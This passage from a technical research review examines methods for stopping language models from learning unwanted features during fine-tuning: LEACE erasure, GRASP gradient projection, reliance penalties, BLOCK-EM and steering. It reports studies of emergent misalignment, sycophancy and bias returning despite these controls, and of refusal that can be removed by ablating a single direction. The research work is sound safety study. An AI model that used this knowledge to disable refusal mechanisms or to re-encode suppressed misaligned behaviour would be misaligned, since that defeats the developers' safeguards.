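2. Fit a LEACE eraser to them and apply it immediately.
3. Pass the erased activations through the layer to get the next layer's input.
4. Fit a new eraser to that input, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

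*LEACE* warns that some of the concept may remain if we run the unedited model once, fit an eraser for every layer, and then switch them all on. This would be simpler, but each edit changes the activations in every later layer.

The earlier ReLU example shows how this can happen. It had a core feature $a$, an unwanted feature $b$ and a unit $h = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$. LEACE turns the activations $(a, b, h)$ into $(a, 0, c)$, with $c = h - b/2$. Suppose the next layer has two units, $u = \text{ReLU}(2k-1)$ and $v = \text{ReLU}(1-2k)$, where $k$ is the last coordinate, which is $h$ in the unedited model and $c$ after the first eraser.

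| $a$ | $b$ | $(u, v)$, unedited model | $(u, v)$, after first eraser | $u + 3v$, after first eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 6 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the unedited model, the two units covary with $b$ along (3, −1). An eraser fitted on that model removes this direction and keeps only $u + 3v$, which is 3 in all four cases. But once the first eraser is on, the units covary with $b$ along (1, 1). The second eraser still removes only (3, −1), and the remaining $u + 3v$ is now positive exactly when $b$ is +1, so a linear probe can read the feature perfectly after both erasures.

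Fitting the second eraser to the edited activations solves this problem. It removes (1, 1) and leaves $u - v$, which averages zero for both values of $b$. However, $|u - v|$ is 2 when $b$ is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so another nonlinear layer can recover the feature again. Scrubbing stops linear probes from finding the feature at any layer, but the information can still pass to later layers in nonlinear form. Only a linear output layer placed directly after the last eraser is unable to use it.

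The position of the erasers therefore matters. Belrose and colleagues put theirs at the input of each transformer block, just after normalization. In a residual network, such an eraser changes the block's input but not the residual stream that bypasses the block, so a student scrubbed this way would need one more eraser before its final classifier.

Fitting erasers in sequence also requires a lot of storage or compute. Storing the activations took up to 500 GB in their experiments, and recomputing them for each layer instead makes compute grow with the square of the number of layers. Refreshing the erasers during training could take fewer resources. If all the erasers are already active, each training batch produces activations that the lower erasers have edited, so running averages over recent batches would approximate the sequential fit. Nobody appears to have tested this.

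### The cost of scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using labels from an automatic tagger. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and evaluated the models on another 4.2 million. As a control, they erased a random subspace of the same dimension at each layer, drawing a new one for every batch. They report perplexity on a logarithmic scale, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

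| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

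Random erasure barely raised the loss, so the damage came from the particular directions that LEACE removed. It was severe enough that three of the Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context. The damage also depends partly on the eraser. SAL, a similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations, raised the loss to between 3.16 and 4.69.

Older erasure methods such as INLP would have done too much damage to be applied at every layer. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared erasure methods by their effect on BERT's accuracy at filling in missing words, which was 57.0% without edits. For one linguistic property, LEACE removed 41 directions and accuracy fell to 48.2%, compared with 56.5% for its random control. INLP removed 738 directions, and its random control reduced accuracy to 9.2%.

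Scrubbing supervisor errors might harm the model less than scrubbing part of speech. Grammar is central to predicting the next word. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags also removes 17 directions, while erasing the errors on a yes/no task within each true class removes at most two. But supervisors tend to err on hard questions, so those directions may also carry information the student needs to answer them.

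None of the scrubbed models were trained further, so the experiment measures how much the finished models depended on part of speech and gives no direct evidence about regrowth. If someone trained them with the erasers on, the loss would probably fall, either because the models adapted to working without the concept or because they learned to encode it nonlinearly. The loss alone wouldn't show which had happened. A limited search found no study that added scrubbing to training.

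### Training with erasure active at every layer

The closest experiment comes from work on making chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this direction during fine-tuning while the training examples rewarded refusal. They wanted refusal to regrow so that it would be harder to disable afterwards. They removed the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, with probability $p$. At $p = 1$, they removed it at every layer and token.

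It did regrow and persisted when the eraser was off. They also tested the trained models by removing either the original direction or one newly computed from the trained model, similar to the fresh-erasure test in the small residual network. At $p = 0.3$, Llama 3 8B mostly kept refusing without the original direction but mostly stopped without the new one, as one would expect from linear re-encoding. At $p = 0.7$ and above, removing either direction had almost no effect.

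The second pattern could mean that the models had encoded refusal nonlinearly, spread it over several linear directions, or based it on a related feature such as harmfulness, which Fel and colleagues note that language models encode separately from refusal. Xie and colleagues did not fit the probes that would distinguish these explanations. Still, erasing at every layer did not stop the models from learning what the labels rewarded, and it made the learned behavior harder to erase again. If supervisor errors behave the same way, erasing them at every layer during training could make the student's errors harder to remove.

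The comparison is loose because the researchers projected out a single direction instead of using LEACE, trained for only one pass through the data, and updated the weights through small adapters. Refusal is also a behavior the model had already learned well.

Evidence on refreshing the direction in this setting is mixed. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, recomputed the refusal direction for every batch and removed it only from harmful requests. Their models learned to refuse without it. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction and, separately, using a different direction for each layer, but their trained models still depended on a removable direction. They found the recomputed directions unstable and often unable to control refusal, so their refreshed eraser may have removed the wrong direction. An eraser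 for supervisor errors could have the same problem if it relied on small batches of trusted answers.

### How often and at how many layers

How often someone refits an eraser and how many layers it covers are separate choices.

| Erasure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one layer | The old direction at that layer | A new linear direction at that layer; any encoding above it |
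| Refreshed, one layer | Lasting linear encodings at that layer | A nonlinear code at that layer; any encoding above it |
| Fixed, every layer | The old directions at every layer | New linear directions at any layer |
| Refreshed, every layer | Lasting linear encodings at every layer | Nonlinear codes passed from layer to layer; linear encodings between refits |

Experiments on other features support the two single-layer rows. The refusal results partly support the row for a fixed erasure at every layer. The last row is an inference from the ReLU example and the single-layer experiments.

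Refreshing at every layer would be the strongest of the four, particularly with a final eraser directly before a linear classifier. Just after each refit, the student's average score within each true class would then be the same on items the supervisor got wrong as on items it got right. But frequent refits can also destroy the core features the student needs for the task, as they did in the small residual network with a linear head. Erasing at every layer would repeat that risk throughout the network.

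### Removing the erasers after training

A developer might want to use erasers only during training, so that the finished model is ordinary. Removing a fixed projection after training is dangerous, because the frozen old encoding of the feature takes effect again. In the two-layer linear model, when a student had fully regrown the feature, removing the projection doubled the student's reliance on it.

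Weight decay shrinks the old route only slowly. With the small residual network's settings (a learning rate of 0.05, a weight decay of 0.001 and 6,000 steps), each frozen weight in the linear model would shrink by about 26%. The old route multiplies two of these weights, so about 55% of it would remain. A student that had fully regained its reliance on length would then overrate long essays about one and a half times as much as its supervisor does.

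The refusal experiments may contain an example of this. With no eraser active at test time, the model trained at $p = 1$ refused 49.5% of harmless requests, compared with 20.0% for the model trained at $p = 0$. The rate would increase like this if the old and new refusal mechanisms added together. However, other training details also affected the rate, since ordinary refusal training, with no erasure and without the extra examples used at $p = 0$, gave 39.5%.

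With erasers at every layer, removing them all could do more harm, since each block would receive inputs unlike any it had trained on. Fortunately, there is little reason to remove them. LEACE is a linear map plus a constant, so a developer can merge it exactly into any linear layer that follows it:

$$A(Px + b) + c = (AP)x + (Ab + c)$$

In a transformer, the normalized input to a block goes straight into linear layers, so every eraser in the position that Belrose and colleagues used can be merged into those layers' weights. The merged model gives the same outputs with no extra computation. But the merged erasers are one-time weight edits, so if someone later fine-tunes the model on weak labels, the first gradient step can start to undo them.

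## Limiting what each training step can learn

An eraser limits how well later layers can read the supervisor-error feature, but each training step can still cause the model to encode the feature somewhere else. Several recent methods leave the feature in the activations and instead restrict how training uses it.

### Why keep the feature

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that erasure removes too much. The problem is the new link that the fine-tuning data create between a feature and the task, but erasure removes the feature itself, which the pretrained model may have good uses for. For example, a weak supervisor might get questions with double negatives wrong. If erasure leaves the student unable to detect double negatives, the student won't copy those errors, but it won't answer the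 questions correctly either.

Fel and colleagues likewise allow a model that screens résumés to represent an applicant's gender, as long as the score doesn't depend on gender. Keeping the supervisor-error feature also means that a developer could still read it with a probe to flag questions that the supervisor probably got wrong.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that erasure can also prevent a model from learning its training task. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad behavior, such as reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf projected a "reckless persona" subspace out of a 14-billion-parameter model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its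 training data, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The two scores are not independent, because the same alignment ratings determine both. The bad advice did not return during the run even though the data rewarded it, so this is also a counterexample to quick re-emergence.

### How GRASP works

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call their method GRASP. It needs no labels for the unwanted feature, but it fine-tunes the model twice:

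1. Fine-tune normally and record the total change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to split each $\Delta W$ into simple patterns. Each pattern reads one input direction $v$ and writes to one output direction $u$. Keep $u$ and $v$ for the largest pattern, as unit vectors.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights, restart from the original model, and subtract that pattern from every gradient $g$:

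$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top$$

Suppose a layer's inputs are an essay's length and its quality, in that order, and normal fine-tuning changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$. The largest pattern reads length and writes to the first output, so $u = v = (1, 0)$. When a gradient $g$ arrives in the second run, GRASP removes one entry:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

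The layer keeps whatever use of length it had before fine-tuning, because GRASP changes only the updates. The 3 is still there, so training can write length to the second output instead. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, GRASP blocks one dimension out of a million, so it can work only if fine-tuning puts most of the unwanted change into that dimension.

In two of the three experiments, the largest pattern accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance of the weight update, averaged over matrices. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients after the projection, which could reintroduce some of the pattern. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked this in one model and found that little of it returned. The pattern's average share of the update's size fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

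### Results on three datasets

In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write insecure code, then asked it unrelated questions. The comparison method also projects gradients, but takes its direction from answers that a judge labeled aligned or misaligned.

| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code written |
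|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labeled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP kept 98% of the ordinary model's task score with no misaligned answers. The original model already scored 39.9%, so GRASP kept 97% of the gain from fine-tuning.

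The rows for the labeled direction are the most relevant to re-emergence. Misalignment there nearly disappeared after one epoch but came back in the second, even though the projection was still applied. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to re-encoding along new directions. The misalignment rates fit that explanation but can't show where in the model the change happened.

The other experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. After training on subtly wrong medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% and matched ordinary fine-tuning on the medical task. This fivefold reduction is based on few misaligned answers, roughly 20 out of 800 compared with 4.

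The third dataset consisted of financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. GRASP raised it to 0.397, less than half the increase. The GRASP model's financial answers also had more substance than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model (0.99 against 0.77 out of 5). But the model scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so on this dataset GRASP mostly reduced the harm that fine-tuning caused.

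### Whether supervisor errors would dominate the update

GRASP relies on the unwanted signal being the largest coherent part of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds when the data link a feature to the task in a way that is unlikely under the pretrained model, because unlikely data produce large gradients. They also assume the task is complex enough to spread over many patterns.

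Supervisor errors may not meet these conditions. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on labels from the supervisor that gets 80% of questions wrong when a feature is present and 5% otherwise. Its weights start at zero, and it has two standardized inputs, the true answer (+1 or −1) and the true answer multiplied by the feature. In the first gradient step, each weight changes in proportion to the covariance between its input and the weak label. This covariance is 0.6 for the true answer and −0.6 for the product, so neither dominates. For the other supervisor, which was wrong on 25% of items with the feature and 18.75% of the rest, the values are 0.6 and −0.05. The true answer's signal is then 12 times as strong, so GRASP would probably block the truth.

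The paper's identification theorem gives the same warning. If the task spreads evenly over $r$ patterns, and sampling noise is negligible, then the overlap between GRASP's pattern and the unwanted one (1 for a perfect match) is at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r}} \cdot \frac{\text{strength of the task signal}}{\text{strength of the unwanted signal}}$$

With a ratio of 12, this bound gives a guarantee only if $r$ is above 576. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to each weight matrix, with a rank of at most 32. A yes/no task that the student already learned in pretraining might need only one or two patterns.

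GRASP may be better suited to training after an erasure. A student that already fits the truth has little left to learn from the weak labels except their errors, and in the two-layer linear theory, the update that rebuilds an erased feature starts as a single pattern. A developer could therefore erase the feature, continue training on the weak labels, and record the largest pattern in the weight change. They could then return to the erased student and retrain it with that pattern blocked. Nobody appears to have tried this.

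### Directions that a frozen projection leaves open

Even a correctly identified pattern can go out of date. In the two-layer model, after a one-time weight edit, the feature starts to regrow along the direction that the head reads. Blocking that direction stops the regrowth as long as the head keeps pointing the same way. If other learning rotates the head by an angle $\theta$, regrowth resumes at $\sin^2\theta$ times the unblocked rate, which is 3% of that rate at 10 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees. GRASP computes its patterns once and never updates them, and the paper's longest run is three epochs.

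The source of the directions also matters a lot. Nadaf tried projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradients instead of the activations, which left the misalignment rate almost unchanged at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. That subspace came from the original model's activations on identical replies attributed to a reckless or a cautious speaker. It captures how the model represents the persona, which need not match the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. GRASP avoids this mismatch by taking its directions from the weight changes.

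However, Nadaf also tried a method closer to GRASP, blocking updates along directions taken from the weight changes of other misaligned models. The rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. This isn't a failed replication, because the directions came from fine-tuning on different datasets and the two papers used different models and questions. But it suggests that complete removal, as on insecure code, may be unusual.

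### Penalties on reliance

Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss instead of changing the gradients directly. Let $z$ be the activations at some layer, $s(z)$ the output score that the rest of the network computes from them, and $v$ the direction of the unwanted feature. Two of their measures of reliance are

$$\nu_{\text{grad}} = \nabla s(z)^\top v, \qquad \nu_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}} = \big(\nabla s(z)^\top v\big)\big(z^\top v\big)$$

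and the model trains on the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\nu^2$. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit along $v$, and an example's activation along $v$ is 4, the gradient form gives 0.5 and the gradient-times-input form gives 2.

A trainable encoder can lower the gradient form of the penalty just by rescaling the feature. If it makes the feature ten times larger, the upper layers can use a weight one tenth as large, which leaves the output unchanged and cuts the penalty to a hundredth of its value. This rescaling doesn't change the gradient-times-input form, but the encoder can lower that penalty by no longer representing the feature. A penalty on using the feature can therefore end up erasing it.

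This happened in some of the Waterbirds runs, where the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. The original background probe stayed nearly perfect under the gradient form but fell to around chance under the penalties that gave the highest accuracy. Some of the best scores therefore came from models that no longer represented the background in its original direction. Fel and colleagues suggest blocking the gradient through $z^\top v$, so that the penalty changes only the upper layers. When they froze the encoder, all their penalties scored above 94% and the original probe still worked.

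### What a penalty does under weak labels

Fel and colleagues prove a result for a linear readout on fixed activations. If some solution with the lowest possible task loss ignores the feature, a penalty of any strength removes all reliance on the feature without raising the task loss. This condition holds on Waterbirds, but it fails with weak labels whenever the feature predicts the supervisor's errors.

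The penalty then has to compete with the label loss. In the essay example with uncorrelated features and squared loss, minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\beta_u - \beta_u)^2 + \lambda\hat\beta_u^2$ gives

$$\hat\beta_u = \frac{\beta_u}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

so $\lambda = 0.5$ leaves half of the reliance on length and $\lambda = 2$ leaves a fifth. If length has a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of core features, the student can shift its weight to that combination instead. At $\lambda = 0.5$, only 16% of the reliance on length remains, but the student still copies 81% of the supervisor's mean squared error. A stronger penalty would barely help.

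A student trained on yes/no labels can keep more of its reliance on the feature and still answer accurately, because only the more probable answer counts. With the earlier supervisor, whose error rates are 80% and 5%, and a student that can identify the truth, the feature lowers the student's log-odds for the true answer by 4.33 if there is no penalty. With a gradient penalty on the feature (coded as 0 or 1), the student goes back to giving the true answer on every item once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.015, when it still has 45% of its original reliance.

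But the label loss stays about 0.06 nats above its minimum in this example, so further training still favors any change that lowers the label loss while avoiding the penalty. The calculation also assumes fixed activations, but a trainable encoder can move the feature to where the penalty doesn't affect it between refreshes of $v$.

### Sycophancy in preference training

The language-model test of reliance penalties used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one reply over another. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on about 125,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. To measure sycophancy, they asked a multiple-choice question, challenged the model's answer, and counted how often the model changed it.

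Ordinary DPO on these data makes the model more sycophantic, although an AI judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and these signs appeared more often in the rejected replies. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) discovered the effect in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and found that removing up to 60,000 examples did little to reduce it. Six other training objectives that contrast good and bad replies produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. This is probably because the larger Qwen model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one, so the difference between their replies reflects the trait even when no single reply shows it.

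Fel and colleagues found a direction by comparing the model's average activations in conversations where it gave in with those where it held to a correct answer. They applied the gradient-times-input penalty along that direction at layer 17 of 32. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while average accuracy on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. Data filtering, reward penalties and prompts that ask for the unwanted behavior did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and useful learning.

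The feature remained readable. The original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly fitted linear probe detected sycophancy perfectly throughout training. Copying five consecutive layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy.

The sycophancy experiment is usefully similar to weak supervision, because a developer without trusted answers also can't find the supervisor's errors by inspecting single labels. But the penalized model fitted the preference data about as well as the ordinary one, so fitting the data apparently didn't require sycophancy. A fixed penalty direction also worked, as one would expect if the labels put little pressure on the model to re-encode the feature. Labels containing supervisor errors would put more pressure on it to do so. A good choice of penalty also doesn't seem to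 carry over between settings. Adding noise to the feature and swapping it between examples both worked well on Waterbirds but failed here.

### Penalties under longer training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a similar penalty for longer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find 20 features in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B that control emergent misalignment. Adding these features to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them from a misaligned model repaired it. During fine-tuning, they penalized each feature only when it moved beyond its level in the original model, in the direction associated with misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

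$$\lambda\,\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{current}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

which leaves existing uses of the feature alone.

After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, 40% of the ordinary model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, an intermediate strength cut misalignment by 93% and lowered task performance by 4%.

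When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They then investigated how:

- Freezing every layer above the penalty didn't prevent the return, so the upper layers didn't have to adapt.
- Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's, as the model generated each word, eliminated the misalignment. The signal was therefore already present at that layer.
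- A new search found other features at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower in another long run.

This is re-emergence under a constraint applied at every training step, and it looks much like the re-encoding that the linear theory predicts for a fixed projection. The fine-tuning data rewarded bad advice only on the narrow task, yet misalignment on other topics still returned. Weak labels reward supervisor errors directly, so those errors would probably return sooner.

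Stopping training early is a simpler way to get part of the benefit. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined seven fine-tuning runs on insecure code that ended in misalignment. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared, with a range of 75% to 100%. Early stopping may therefore provide some of the gains from GRASP and BLOCK-EM without either method. In the linear theory, though, a student whose error feature has just been erased has no such period of learning the task before the error starts to return.

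### Steering during training

Preventative steering adds a feature's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so the weights should not have to change to produce it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models with data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest setting, steering reduced sycophancy to 28%, 60% and 76% on the three models, but hallucination only to 70%, 77% and 95%.

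Steering also had side effects. On one model, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, a much larger change than it made to hallucination itself. On another model, steering against sycophancy raised that rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run.

Whether the vector is added or subtracted also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that subtracted a misaligned persona's direction during training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction. This experiment was also a single run, on a 7-billion-parameter model.

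Preventative steering is poorly suited to supervisor errors. Fel and colleagues show that for a linear readout with a constant term, adding the same vector to every example changes the best constant but not the best weights. The vector can supply a trait that is present throughout the dataset, but supervisor errors vary from one item to the next. A developer would have to add the vector only where the supervisor was wrong, and anyone who can identify those items can correct their labels instead.

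## Debiased language models fine-tuned on biased data

Researchers who study social bias have run experiments much like erasing a supervisor-error feature once and then continuing to train on the weak labels. They reduce a language model's gender bias once, fine-tune the model on data in which gender helps predict the labels, and measure the bias again. For example, the model might learn to predict people's occupations from their biographies in a dataset where most nurses are women, so detecting gender helps it guess when a biography is vague. As with a one-time weight edit, nothing constrains the later training, so the linear theory predicts that the bias will return at least as fast as under a fixed projection.

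### Relearning in seven models

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, debiased seven models that predict hidden words in a sentence: four versions of BERT, two of its successor RoBERTa, and one of the smaller ALBERT. They tried three methods, each as a phase of extra training on news commentary:

- Token-level debiasing uses an orthogonal projection in the hidden layers to remove gender information, while training the model to preserve other meaning.
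- Counterfactual data augmentation swaps masculine and feminine words in the training text.
- Dropout debiasing deletes more units at random during training, which may disrupt associations between words.

All three methods reduced bias on three tests of the models' word predictions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict occupations, to rate how similar two sentences are, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with models that had not been debiased, the debiased models were generally less biased on similarity but more biased on the other two tasks.

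To see how this happened, Kaneko and colleagues measured bias every 500 steps, up to step 5,500, in one BERT model and one RoBERTa model. Bias rose on all three tasks. They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

A rise in bias during fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that an old bias returned, because bias also rose in models that had not been debiased. Early in training, a classifier has learned too little about occupations to treat men and women very differently. Comparing debiased and ordinary models at the same step is more informative, and it shows that the benefit of debiasing shrank as training continued. Some debiased models were more biased than their ordinary counterparts even early on.

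The similarity task suggests that short training can hide relearning. Its dataset has only 5,700 training examples, so the longest run under the main experiment's settings would have taken about 1,800 steps. Debiasing appeared to work on this task in the main experiment, but bias was still rising in the runs of 5,500 steps. The other two datasets were more skewed towards masculine words and much larger (251,000 and 392,700 examples), so the experiment can't separate the effects of skew and size.

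### Mitigation that partly survived

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa on one labeled dataset while reducing the model's bias, replaced the final classifier, and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without bias mitigation. For hate speech, they penalized the model when removing a group's name, such as "Muslim", changed its prediction. For occupations, they trained the encoder to prevent a second classifier from detecting gender.

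The table shows the bias after the final training. For hate speech, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each group's name and the overall rate. For occupations, it is the average gap in true positive rate between men and women. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Earlier data → final data | No earlier training | Earlier training, no mitigation | Earlier training with mitigation | Mitigation in final training |
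|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, one half → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Biographies, one half → other half | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

Models that had earlier training with mitigation always showed less bias than models with no earlier training, but much of the improvement came from the extra data. In the Stormfront-to-Gab experiment, earlier training with mitigation lowered bias by 7.8 points, and earlier training without it lowered bias by 6.0. The 1.8-point difference is within the variation between runs. The effect of mitigation carried over most clearly between the two halves of the Gab data, where mitigation itself lowered bias by 7.7 points, compared with only 0.6 on biographies.

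*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) criticizes earlier work on debiased training data for a similar reason. Those studies usually compared the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one, so they couldn't separate the effect of debiased data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Jin and colleagues also examined why some mitigation survived. In the hate-speech models, they measured how much predictions depended on group names and how strongly a small change in the weights would alter that dependence. Both were smaller after mitigation and stayed small throughout later fine-tuning. They suggest that mitigation lasts when earlier training finds weights that satisfy both the task and the penalty. This explanation is discouraging for weak supervision, because no such weights exist when the feature predicts the supervisor's errors.

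### Why the results differ

Jin and colleagues used six datasets covering three kinds of bias, and concluded that fine-tuning only partly preserves mitigation. Kaneko and colleagues instead describe that paper as claiming, based on two gender datasets, that fine-tuning doesn't affect debiased models. The two papers conflict less than this description suggests, because bias can rise during fine-tuning and still end lower than it would have without mitigation.

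The debiasing method probably explains part of the remaining difference. Jin and colleagues reduced bias while the model was learning a task similar to the later one. When their models started training on the second hate-speech dataset, they could already detect much of the hate speech without relying on group names, so using those names would lower the loss less. Kaneko and colleagues debiased their models on general text, which taught the models nothing about doing the later tasks without relying on gender.

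The later training also differed. The hate-speech datasets had about 8,000 and 23,000 training examples, far fewer than the two datasets on which Kaneko and colleagues saw debiasing backfire. The learning rates were lower too, at most $10^{-5}$ compared with up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. On biographies, which both teams used, Jin and colleagues found that little of the debiasing effect carried over. Both teams added a new classifier before the later fine-tuning, so that step can't explain their different results.

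In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) debiased BERT and RoBERTa with counterfactual data augmentation, then fine-tuned them on the same three kinds of task as Kaneko and colleagues, but with at most 20,000 examples for occupations and inference. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were less biased than the ordinary versions on every task, though sometimes only slightly. This suggests that the amount of fine-tuning data matters, but the researchers also debiased their models for 150 epochs, which reduced BERT's accuracy on occupations from 72.2% to 66.8%.

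### Forgetting and ProSocialTuning

Liu, Afshari and colleagues attribute relearning to forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new. They estimated how much each of BERT's attention heads, the components that move information between words, contributed to stereotyped predictions before and after debiasing. Debiasing reduced the contribution of some heads, but later fine-tuning changed the pattern of contributions again.

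Their remedy, ProSocialTuning, holds the successfully debiased heads near their debiased weights. During fine-tuning, it minimizes

$$\text{task loss} + \gamma \sum_h a_h \lVert \theta_h - \theta_h^{\text{debiased}} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_h$ is the weights of head $h$, the sum covers only heads that became less biased, and $a_h$ is larger for heads that matter more for performance on new data. The researchers estimate this importance by adding noise to the weights and checking how much noise each can tolerate.

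The evaluation used two measures. The first, StereoSet, tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and an unbiased model scores 50. The second is bias on the task itself, where lower is better. The debiased BERT model scored 53.20 on StereoSet before fine-tuning.

| Later task | StereoSet, ordinary fine-tuning | StereoSet, ProSocialTuning | Task bias, ordinary fine-tuning | Task bias, ProSocialTuning |
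|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 54.53 | 53.55 | 0.184 | 0.169 |
| Inference | 54.94 | 53.96 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Occupations | 54.78 | 54.67 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

ProSocialTuning reduced relearning on both measures, but the task where it worked best depends on the measure. On occupations, it removed most of the task bias but prevented only 7% of the rise in the StereoSet score. The sentences used to find biased heads were about gender and occupations, which may explain the large reduction in task bias. ProSocialTuning also lowered BERT's accuracy on occupations by another 0.7 points, to 66.1%.

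The experiments don't establish that the bias returns because the model forgets its debiasing. If forgetting is the cause, the bias should return even after further training on data where it doesn't help predict the labels, whereas if the labels are the cause, it should return mainly on data where it does help. Liu, Afshari and colleagues varied the share of examples containing feminine words from 0% to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily change how well gender predicts the labels. A better control would be the one suggested earlier for weak supervision, which uses equally accurate labels with random errors.

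They also propose that the debiased model's bias before fine-tuning is an approximate lower bound on its bias afterward. The StereoSet score stayed close to this level with only 100 training examples and rose with larger training sets. But they observed this bound with biased data, and fine-tuning on data that actively discourage stereotypes could presumably reduce bias further.

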